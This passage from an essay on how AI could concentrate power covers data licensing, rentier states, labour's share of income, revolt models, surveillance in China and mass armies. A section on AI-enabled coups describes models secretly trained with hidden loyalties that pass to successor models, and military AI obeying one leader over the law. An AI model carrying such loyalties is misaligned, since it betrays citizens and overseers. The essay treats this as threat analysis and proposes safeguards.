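The restrictions are hardest on newcomers and those with little money. A company that crawled the web in 2022 still has its copy. A newcomer can download old pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, but new pages are harder to get. By April 2024, sites were restricting Common Crawl's crawler about as often as they restricted Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues warn that university researchers lose access too.

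### Who can pay for access

An AI company can offer to pay a publisher that has shut it out. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The buyers include some of the largest technology companies. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* reports that Condé Nast has sold licences to OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years.

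A $50 million annual licence is a small expense for a frontier developer, equal to about 0.3% of OpenAI's reported bill for cloud compute in 2025. Twenty such licences would cost $1 billion a year, which OpenAI could probably find but most start-ups could not. Legal settlements also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about 5% of the annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by the end of March 2026, but it would bankrupt nearly any new entrant.

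Still, a licence that several companies can buy is a weaker barrier than a chip that only one can own. Data is non-rival, so Condé Nast can sell the same articles three times and could sell them a fourth. An exclusive contract, or a price that only the largest companies can pay, could prevent that fourth sale. Some publishers are trying a collective licence with a fee that rises with the buyer's revenue, so that newcomers can start cheaply. Yahoo was the first to sign up, according to Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

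Deals between news publishers and AI companies are also moving away from training, The Media Copilot reports. Digiday finds that their value to publishers now lies mainly in letting AI systems look up articles while answering users' questions. An AI company can train on an old article once and keep what the model learned, but it needs continued access to get current news. Publishers therefore have continuing leverage, provided they can enforce a refusal to give that access.

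Large platforms can pressure publishers to grant access to their data by tying it to something else the publishers need. In October 2026, Meta published new terms for businesses that use its advertising and other commercial tools. The terms would have let Meta crawl websites linked to those businesses' accounts. Publishers could not refuse that clause without giving up the tools, according to *Nieoficjalnie*, a report on a Polish media trade site. Meta deleted the word "training" from the terms, but Polish publishers still complained to the national competition authority. Meta suspended the changes on 5 November. The publishers won at least a delay by complaining together to a regulator, which would have been hard for any single newspaper to do.

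### Governments as holders of data

Governments can require people to supply data that companies would struggle to buy. A taxpayer, for example, cannot withhold a tax return to get a better price for the information in it. The low price of data in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues therefore matters less for government records than the rules on who may see them.

Keeping records in separate offices limits what any one official can learn. A benefits office has a list of people who claim disability payments, and a licensing office has a list of taxi drivers, but only someone with both lists can look for people who appear on both. Joining the lists can reveal fraud. It also means that an official who wants to know everything about one citizen no longer has to ask several offices, whose staff might refuse.

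In March 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, that told federal agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records as far as the law allows. The main limit is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies from sharing a person's records without that person's written consent. The act has a long list of exceptions, so how much it restricts sharing depends largely on how broadly agencies and courts read them.

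Government data can also strengthen particular companies. If a public contract allows it, a firm that trains a model on hospital records might return the records but keep the model. It could then sell the model elsewhere, while rivals would have no similar data to train on. A government can avoid this by giving several firms access to the data on the same terms, or by keeping the rights to the model. It can also publish data such as maps or weather records, but publishing medical records would be reckless.

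### Why data may matter less than compute

Data is probably a weaker source of control than chips. Developers can use one model to write practice material, known as synthetic data, for another. They can also train a model by trial and error. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Training this way takes far fewer examples from people, at least where a program can check the result.

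Rivals can also copy what a model has learned without ever seeing the original data. They put many questions to a leading model and train their own on its answers. Vincent and colleagues observe that AI companies, which themselves trained on other people's work, now face this problem from their competitors. The best open-weight models are still close behind the best closed ones, so whatever private data the leaders hold has not kept followers away. (That short gap has other causes too, such as published research.)

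But these methods use a lot of compute. Writing synthetic data means running a model for a long time, and trial and error means running it repeatedly on the same problem. If these methods replace data from people, a newcomer will worry less about licences and more about chips, which are already concentrated. Publishers and users would also lose some bargaining power, because AI companies would need less from them.

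Neither method can supply facts that a model can't work out, such as what happened in a courtroom this morning or which of a company's employees went to a union meeting last night. Someone has to observe and record these facts. Personal records and fresh news are therefore likely to stay valuable even if developers stop needing most of the old web. A developer that can imitate a rival's model in a few months still can't reproduce a government's tax files or a phone company's location records.

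## When governments and employers depend less on people's work and taxes

A government that lives on taxes gets richer when its citizens do, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. An employer who can't easily replace skilled staff has a similar reason to pay them well. The second of the four claims was that the groups who control AI will come to need other people less. If so, these reasons would weaken, and people would have to rely more on votes, laws and goodwill.

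### Why rulers and employers invest in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes a varied economy can collect more if its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and courts, which also improve citizens' lives. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies offered employees free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave for a competitor.

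An AI system that did the same work for less would weaken both the tax motive and the programmer's bargaining position. Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to start with their most junior jobs. In their example, a system does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A cautious company fires nobody but hires fewer graduates. As the systems improve, the hiring freeze spreads to more senior jobs and layoffs follow. Regulation, unions and customers who value personal contact could slow this.

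Teaching is the usual example of a job that might survive because people want a human to do it. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well still want human teachers, but that a state that no longer expects to tax pupils' future wages has less reason to fund their schools.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence economies and states in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they do it without trying because economies and states run on human work and spending. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income, so most of the economy consists of people making things for one another. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

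If AI replaces most human work, most income no longer goes to workers. Companies then have less reason to make what workers want, and governments collect less tax from them. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty may lose business to one that doesn't, and employers owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Expecting automation can also do harm before it arrives. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts better than she could may never learn to do it, and a translation agency may stop training people.

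Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while they control a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the basics. Much more would have to go wrong for the severe outcome to happen, because governments would have to let people go hungry in a very rich economy.

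Governments could respond by taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) compares the possible result with feudalism. He points out that a feudal lord, though violent and greedy, needed peasants to grow his food, as well as a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to them. The owner of sufficiently good robots would need none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then cook, clean and farm the family's land. The family used to pay tax on its profits, wages and purchases, but now it buys and sells so little that there are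 few transactions to tax.

Carvalho thinks this could happen even if AI became cheap and many companies sold it, though he presents it as an unlikely but terrible outcome. The part about taxes is the least convincing, because a government can tax land, buildings and robots by their value even if nobody sells anything. In the seventeenth century, England taxed fireplaces and later windows, partly because officials could count them. The family could escape such a tax only if it were powerful enough to turn the assessors away.

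### A ruler's budget

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, makes the incentive easier to see. A completely selfish ruler takes a share *t* of what workers produce and spends an amount *g* on their health and education. Workers produce 2*a*√*g*, where *a* measures how productive they can be. The square root means that each extra pound of spending helps a little less than the one before. The ruler also receives an income *R* from AI, so he keeps:

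*R* + 2*ta*√*g* − *g*

He should raise spending until the last pound brings in exactly one more pound of tax. An extra pound brings in *ta*/√*g*, which equals 1 when *g* = (*ta*)². With a tax rate of 40%, this gives:

| Workers' productivity (*a*) | Spending on citizens | Workers' output | Tax from workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (before AI) | 16 | 80 | 32 |
| 5 (AI replaces much of their work) | 4 | 20 | 8 |
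| 15 (AI makes them more productive) | 36 | 180 | 72 |

If workers become half as productive, a selfish ruler cuts spending on their schooling to a quarter. Output also falls to a quarter, because workers get less schooling and are half as productive for any given amount of it. If AI makes workers more productive instead, the same ruler spends more on them.

The income from AI, *R*, has no effect on the best level of spending. Even a very rich ruler gains from a school that returns more in tax than it costs. A greedy ruler would take both oil money and taxes, although Drago and Laine suggest that rulers with oil have no reason to ask their people for money. Politics must therefore be part of any explanation of why some resource-rich rulers neglect their people. For example, educated and prosperous citizens are harder to control. A ruler short of money may accept that risk to get a better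 tax base, while a ruler with plenty of oil may not.

The model's biggest omission is elections. A politician who needs votes has to care about the income citizens keep as well as the tax they pay. If he valued both equally, spending in the first row would be 100 instead of 16. It would still fall by three quarters, to 25, when productivity halved, because even a kind government gets less from training people for work that machines do better. But a kind or elected government could use its AI income to give people money and medical care, which the selfish ruler has no reason to do. A cut in job training would therefore be weak evidence that a government had stopped caring about its citizens, and a cut in hospital care for people who will never work again would be much stronger evidence.

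The model also leaves out fear of revolt, the state's need for soldiers and officials, and the possibility that the ruler has a conscience.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil provides an imperfect test, because it gives governments income that depends little on most citizens' work. Political scientists call a state that relies on such income a rentier state. Rentier state theory predicts that these states will be less democratic, because a government that doesn't need to tax people can avoid bargaining with them.

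Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score with its earlier dependence on oil exports, controlling for differences such as average income. Countries that depended more on oil were less democratic, and the pattern wasn't limited to the Middle East. He also found some support for the tax explanation, and evidence that oil revenue pays for repression.

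This kind of comparison can mislead because oil states may differ from other states for reasons that predate their oil income. Bad government, for instance, may keep a country from developing other industries and leave it dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over a much longer period, in some cases back to 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They asked whether each country became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such effect over the long run, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

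Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They argued that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had controlled most of the oil in developing countries and taken much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to receive far more of the money. When they allowed the effect to differ before and after this change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

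The reply is persuasive because the theory is about governments' income, and a country can produce a lot of oil without its government getting much of the money. But Andersen and Ross chose where to divide the two periods after seeing the earlier result, and the later period covers only a few decades, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

If they are right, a government that began to live on taxes from a few AI companies would look more like a rentier state than it does today, even if it raised those taxes to help its citizens. AI profits currently go mostly to companies, much as oil profits did before the 1970s. Kulveit and colleagues raise this concern about sharing out AI profits, and it makes the quality of the government that receives the money very important.

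Oil money has led to very different results for citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's mainly to threats of revolt.

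Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is a much weaker example. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they can't have freed the government from needing to tax people. In the passage Drago and Laine quote, the World Bank blames the poverty on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

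Norway shows that a state can receive large oil income and still serve its citizens. About 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, and its national investment fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite the economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, long before it found oil. When the oil money arrived, the country already had honest officials, working courts, a press that watched the government, and voters who could punish politicians for stealing.

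In a broader study that Drago and Laine also cite, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but much less so for people who live under autocrats. It also suggests that countries should repair their institutions before the money comes in.

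But AI could be harder on people than oil has been. It could give a government a new source of income while making the country's accountants less useful, which oil doesn't do. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. Oil also eventually runs out, which has given Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and bring more women into work.

### Where labour stands in 2026

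Workers still receive most of the income in rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US income at around 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for more than a century. Carvalho cites research that found it had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. Both can be true if the share has fallen by several percentage points from a high level. Carvalho blames much of the fall on companies moving factories abroad and weakening unions, which began decades before ChatGPT.

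Governments still depend heavily on taxes on wages. Personal income taxes, some of which fall on investments, brought in about half of US federal revenue in 2024, and payroll taxes brought in about a third. Corporate taxes brought in only about a tenth, so they would have had to more than quadruple just to replace payroll taxes. This dependence gives governments a strong reason to worry about mass unemployment, at least until they find another source of revenue.

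Drago and Laine suggest watching whether ordinary governments' revenue starts to resemble that of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of revenue in Saudi Arabia. A rising corporate share would be worth noticing, but it could be benign, since voters might have made companies pay more in order to cut taxes on wages or raise pensions. One would therefore also need to know what governments did with the money.

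The clearest sign so far that AI may be displacing workers concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations did much better. One would expect this pattern if companies were saving money by hiring fewer beginners.

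But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after a pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for shocks that affected a whole company, so a general slowdown at one firm can't explain the result. The result might still reflect a slowdown that led many firms to cut junior programmers in particular.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. Their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects of more than one or two per cent. An average over workers of all ages could hide a loss among beginners, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Both studies used data from before the much more capable systems of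 2026. Together they support some concern about beginners' jobs in the United States, but they don't show that employers in general have stopped needing people.

### Whether people stay useful

Machines have made workers more productive for two centuries, and economists often expect AI to do the same. An accountant who can check ten times as many accounts may be worth more to her firm. Whether workers gain as firms add machines depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and capital, such as machines and buildings, when one becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, abundant capital makes workers relatively scarce and valuable, so labour's share of income rises. If it is above 1, labour's share falls as capital grows more abundant.

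In the standard textbook version, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity. Starting from a labour share of 60%, this gives:

| Capital per worker | Labour's share if *σ* = 0.5 | Labour's share if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 60% | 60% |
| 2 times as much | 75% | 51% |
| 8 times as much | 92% | 35% |
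| 1,000 times as much | 99.9% | 5% |

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become concentrated among fewer people. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* applies this argument to a world in which machines can do all human work. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Philip Trammell says he thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past but right about the future, because full automation would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. People who start with more capital could then keep getting further ahead. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

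In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the world doesn't currently work this way. He notes that most estimates put the elasticity well below 1. When societies accumulated more capital in the past, the return on it fell fast enough to keep capital's share from rising sharply.

This is a good objection to predictions of runaway inequality from today's technology, but it doesn't settle what would happen after full automation. Past estimates come from machines that needed people to run them, as a loom needed a weaver. A robot that could do everything the weaver does would need no weaver. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that people in such debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. The most important one here is that automation becomes complete. If people remain essential to even a few important tasks, they could still earn a lot.

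Workers might also earn a lot because customers want a human. Football fans, for example, want to watch people rather than robots. Trammell himself takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share high. In his example, a person gets satisfaction of 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) from *K* units of machine-made goods and 1 − *e*^(−*L*) from *L* units of human work. The most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide is ten times the most that human work can, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the last. If everyone has one unit of human work, labour's share of spending is about 9% with one unit of machine-made goods, 52% with five units and 99% with ten.

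Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero eventually. Other things besides human work will stay scarce, such as land and natural beaches. Governments may keep buying weapons indefinitely, because each wants more than its rivals. People also have limited time and appetite, so choosing a human concert or a human-cooked meal means missing impressive machine-made entertainment or a better meal from a robot. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only about 1.1% of the US economy today, so work that people value for its human touch would have to grow a lot to sustain labour's share. His argument depends on guesses about what very rich people will want, which are hard to check.

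He also points out that a falling labour share needn't mean falling wages. If an economy grows tenfold while labour's share drops from 60% to 12%, total wages double. Higher productivity at work would even give the ruler a budgetary reason to spend more on schools. But citizens could still lose much of their leverage over the government. If it taxes all income at the same rate, a tax strike by every worker would cost it 12% of its revenue, down from 60% before the change.

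The timing of these changes is uncertain. Trammell cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. Beginners in jobs exposed to automation could lose bargaining power much sooner, but the extreme predictions depend on machines being able to do nearly everything.

### Taxing capital and owning shares

Voters who lose wages could still vote to tax the owners of the machines. This is the strongest reason to doubt that democratic governments would neglect their citizens, and Norway shows that voters can benefit from a valuable resource without working to produce it. But democracies have found it difficult to tax the very rich. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) reports the economist Gabriel Zucman's figures for France, where working-class people pay about 45% of their income in tax and middle-class people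 about 50%. The ultra-rich pay 13%, including only 2% in personal income tax.

The rich can also leave to avoid taxes. Carvalho recalls that France sharply raised its top income tax rates in 2013, lost many high earners, raised little money and abandoned the policy the following year. AI companies can move profits on paper by placing their patents and software in a low-tax country, then charging their branches elsewhere to use them. For reasons like these, Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital would have to be global.

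Some capital, such as a finished data centre, is harder to move, however. A government can tax the building and its electricity regardless of what the company reports in its accounts. The company could build its next data centre elsewhere, which limits how high the tax can go. While firms still need both workers and machines, a tax that drives away investment could also lower wages. That effect would shrink if machines replaced workers, so the case for taxing capital should get stronger as wages become less reliable.

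People who own shares would receive part of the profits without any new tax. Many workers already own some through their pensions, and a shareholder doesn't need to be useful to a company to get a dividend. But the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all household-owned shares, so dividends would replace only a small part of most families' lost wages. Trammell and Patel add that some of the largest gains have gone to private companies. When they wrote, the Sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in xAI, but an ordinary American could not buy one through a workplace retirement account.

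Shares also give their owners less leverage than work does. A nurse who refuses to come in leaves her hospital short of staff. If she owns a thousandth of one per cent of an AI company and sells it in protest, somebody else buys it and the company keeps operating. Her dividends would depend on courts and officials continuing to protect small shareholders after the company had stopped needing them.

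## When armies, police and administrations need fewer people

A government that could do without most people's work and taxes would still need somebody to carry out its orders. Breaking up a large demonstration, for example, takes hundreds of police officers. This need has protected people who had no other leverage, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

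In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed an official named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, but senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. He gave up within five days.

Rulers have lost power when their soldiers would not use force against civilians. In 1917, the Petrograd garrison had orders to fire on the crowds but mutinied and joined them, and Tsar Nicholas II lost his throne. In the Philippines in 1986, troops sent to crush a small army rebellion stopped when civilians blocked the road, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country a few days later.

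A ruler needs only enough people to obey, and can often replace those who won't. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him and found other officers who would.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to how many people take part. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and they come from more parts of society, so a soldier facing the crowd is more likely to have a relative in it. Campaigns did much better when soldiers and police changed sides.

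Chenoweth also found that every campaign in the data in which at least 3.5% of the population actively participated had succeeded. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

The difference in success between peaceful and armed campaigns may partly reflect the regimes they faced, if organisers choose peaceful methods where a regime already looks weak and take up arms where it would shoot marchers. Soldiers may also desert a ruler because he is about to fall, so a link between defection and success doesn't prove that defection caused the success.

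Chenoweth later pointed out that the 3.5% rule also has exceptions. The 2011 uprising in Bahrain failed even though well over 3.5% of the population supported it. Bahrain's rulers had recruited many of their police abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. Few of these men had relatives among the protesters, and machines doing the same work would have no family ties to them at all.

Civil resistance has also become less successful. In the Weatherhead Center interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at about 50% over the whole dataset and 33% over its last eight years, which ended in 2017. Sojourners' *Why Today’s Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful* cites figures from Chenoweth that show a steeper fall, from around 70% in the 1990s to around 30% between 2010 and 2017. Protesters did unusually well in the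 1990s because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left many governments without a protector. Nonviolent campaigns were still more successful than violent ones.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline in the success rate of nonviolent campaigns to both cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves. AI can't be the main cause, since the decline began before most governments had much of it.

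### When revolt pays

Citizens can have leverage over a ruler without rebelling if he believes they might. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a simple condition for when the threat of revolt is credible. Let *θ* (theta) be the share of a country's income that the rich hold and *μ* (mu) the share that a revolt would destroy. Citizens keep 1 − *θ* if they stay at home and take all that survives, 1 − *μ*, if they revolt. They therefore gain from revolting when the rich hold more than the revolt would destroy (*θ* > *μ*).

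Suppose a country's income is 100, the rich hold 80, and a revolt would destroy 60. Citizens would revolt, because they would have 40 afterwards and have only 20 now. The rich would do better to give citizens another 20 first, since they would keep 60 instead of losing everything.

A promise to share wealth may not be enough, because the rich can break it once the protests end. A right to vote is harder to take back than a subsidy, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites have sometimes extended the vote, as in nineteenth-century Britain.

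In their basic model, a revolt always succeeds. To see what automated policing might do, one can add an assumption that a revolt succeeds only with probability *p*, and that defeated rebels get nothing. Revolt then pays when *p*(1 − *μ*) is greater than 1 − *θ*. The chances of success below are invented for illustration:

| Income held by the rich | Income destroyed by revolt | Chance of success | Citizens expect from revolt | Citizens have without it | Does revolt pay? |
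|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 100% | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 80 | 60 | 40% | 16 | 20 | No |
| 90 | 60 | 40% | 16 | 10 | Yes |

When better policing cuts the chance of success to 40%, revolt is worth an average of 16 to citizens, less than the 20 they already have, so they stay at home. The rich no longer have to give them anything, and could take almost 4 of the citizens' 20 before revolt became worthwhile again.

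If AI also moves income from workers to owners, as in the last row, citizens have less to lose, and revolt is again worth the risk at the same odds. To prevent it, the owners would have to share some income or push the chance of success below 25%.

The result also depends on what happens to people who lose. If defeated rebels kept 10 instead of nothing, a revolt with a 40% chance of success would be worth 22 on average (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10), and citizens with 20 would revolt. A government can therefore deter revolt by identifying and punishing participants afterwards, even if it is no better at stopping them during the revolt.

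The model is useful for showing how citizens can lose power without any violence, but it assumes that people decide whether to revolt by comparing average incomes. In reality, many will risk prison for a cause, and many others will hope that their neighbours take the risk for them.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Coups need accomplices, though sometimes not many. In *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar writes that a few battalions have been enough on several occasions because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. The plotters still had to find those battalions and trust every officer who knew the plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that launching a coup or invading a country takes many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects this limit to disappear as AI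 replaces those people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers:

- Open loyalty to one person. A head of state could have the army's AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. If he later cancelled an election, those systems would carry on working for him.
- Hidden loyalty. A senior person at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve his interests. If those models helped to build the next ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and governments might later buy systems that contained it.
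- Exclusive access. A small group could have the only systems capable of planning, hacking or designing weapons at a very high level, while everyone who might oppose it had much weaker ones.

Replacing officials with AI would make all of these worse. As Hadshar points out, the people who might have objected would no longer be there, and the AI systems may have no way to report wrongdoing.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that military systems obey the law rather than any individual. They want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and they want security strong enough that nobody can alter a model unnoticed. They would also give several institutions access to the most capable systems.

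These safeguards could be stronger than the human ones they replace. A reliable AI system that refused an illegal order would have no family or pension to threaten, and all its copies would refuse together. But somebody has to decide what counts as illegal, and the president and the courts may disagree about that in a constitutional crisis. Developers and defence ministries have already quarrelled over who sets the rules for military AI. Powerful people might also remove safeguards that got in their way, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

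This argument rests on scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. According to 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never have coups of any kind. That record is reassuring about the next few years but less so about a future with automated armies, because every coup in that record needed human soldiers.

However, a would-be dictator wouldn't have to automate the whole army. If a few battalions can be enough to seize power today, an equivalent force of machines might be enough later, as long as the remaining human soldiers stayed in their barracks. Much would then depend on whether those soldiers were willing to fight machines on behalf of an elected government.

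### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Secret police used to need many people. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants, and still couldn't save the regime. Facial recognition cameras can do some of the surveillance that once required these people.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps a government keep control. The study identified about 28,000 contracts in which Chinese police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies, out of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The study then matched the purchases to 9,267 local episodes of unrest that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020.

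They first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, following each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, security agencies' purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies). Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

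A booming city might have both more protests and more money for police, which would make unrest appear to affect police purchases more than it did. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a given place would have unrest too. The weather should have little direct effect on police purchases, so the differences in unrest it predicts can be treated as roughly random. Unrest predicted this way was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

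It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most were often those with the most unrest. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually brings more unrest, and found that it had a smaller effect in places that already had a lot of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras on their own made no clear difference.

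Facial-recognition contracts for civilian bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects modern, well-run local governments.

In the same study, police departments that had bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they did hire worked at desks instead of on patrol. The companies that won contracts after local unrest released almost 50% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Security spending of this kind could help a few AI companies pull ahead.

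The evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases of it. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it meets that standard once Beraja and colleagues allow for differences in population. The amount of facial recognition in each place isn't random, even if the weather is, so some other difference between places could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also couldn't observe how the police used their systems. People may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, or because officers had already detained the organisers.

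Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threatened boycotts. Preventing such events is much easier than surviving a national crisis. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The study also provides no evidence on whether soldiers or police would obey an order to shoot.

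### What mass armies won for citizens

Technology has changed how many soldiers rulers need before. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which the powers were at war:

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
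| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies mainly to railways. An army on foot had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, and one with millions of men would soon have starved. Railways could feed such an army and move it quickly. France first used them on a large scale in war in 1859, and great powers' wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average after that year than before. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference to army size.

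Around 1970, guided missiles began to let governments strike accurately from a distance. Wartime forces then shrank, and the share of the population in uniform fell to roughly its level before the railways.

The two world wars account for much of the rise in mobilisation. The evidence for the fall is thinner because there have been few wars involving great powers since 1970, and dates alone can't separate the effect of missiles from that of other changes around then. The case for railways is stronger because countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and governments generally weren't building the extra track in anticipation of a war.

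Before the mass army, a ruler with enough money could hire foreign soldiers instead of depending on his own subjects. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century, and more than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Governments that wanted millions of soldiers couldn't hire that many abroad, so they had to call up their own citizens, increasingly including the better-off. Most great powers, including Austria (1868), Russia (1874) and France (1905), ended the last special exemptions for better-off men only after the railways came.

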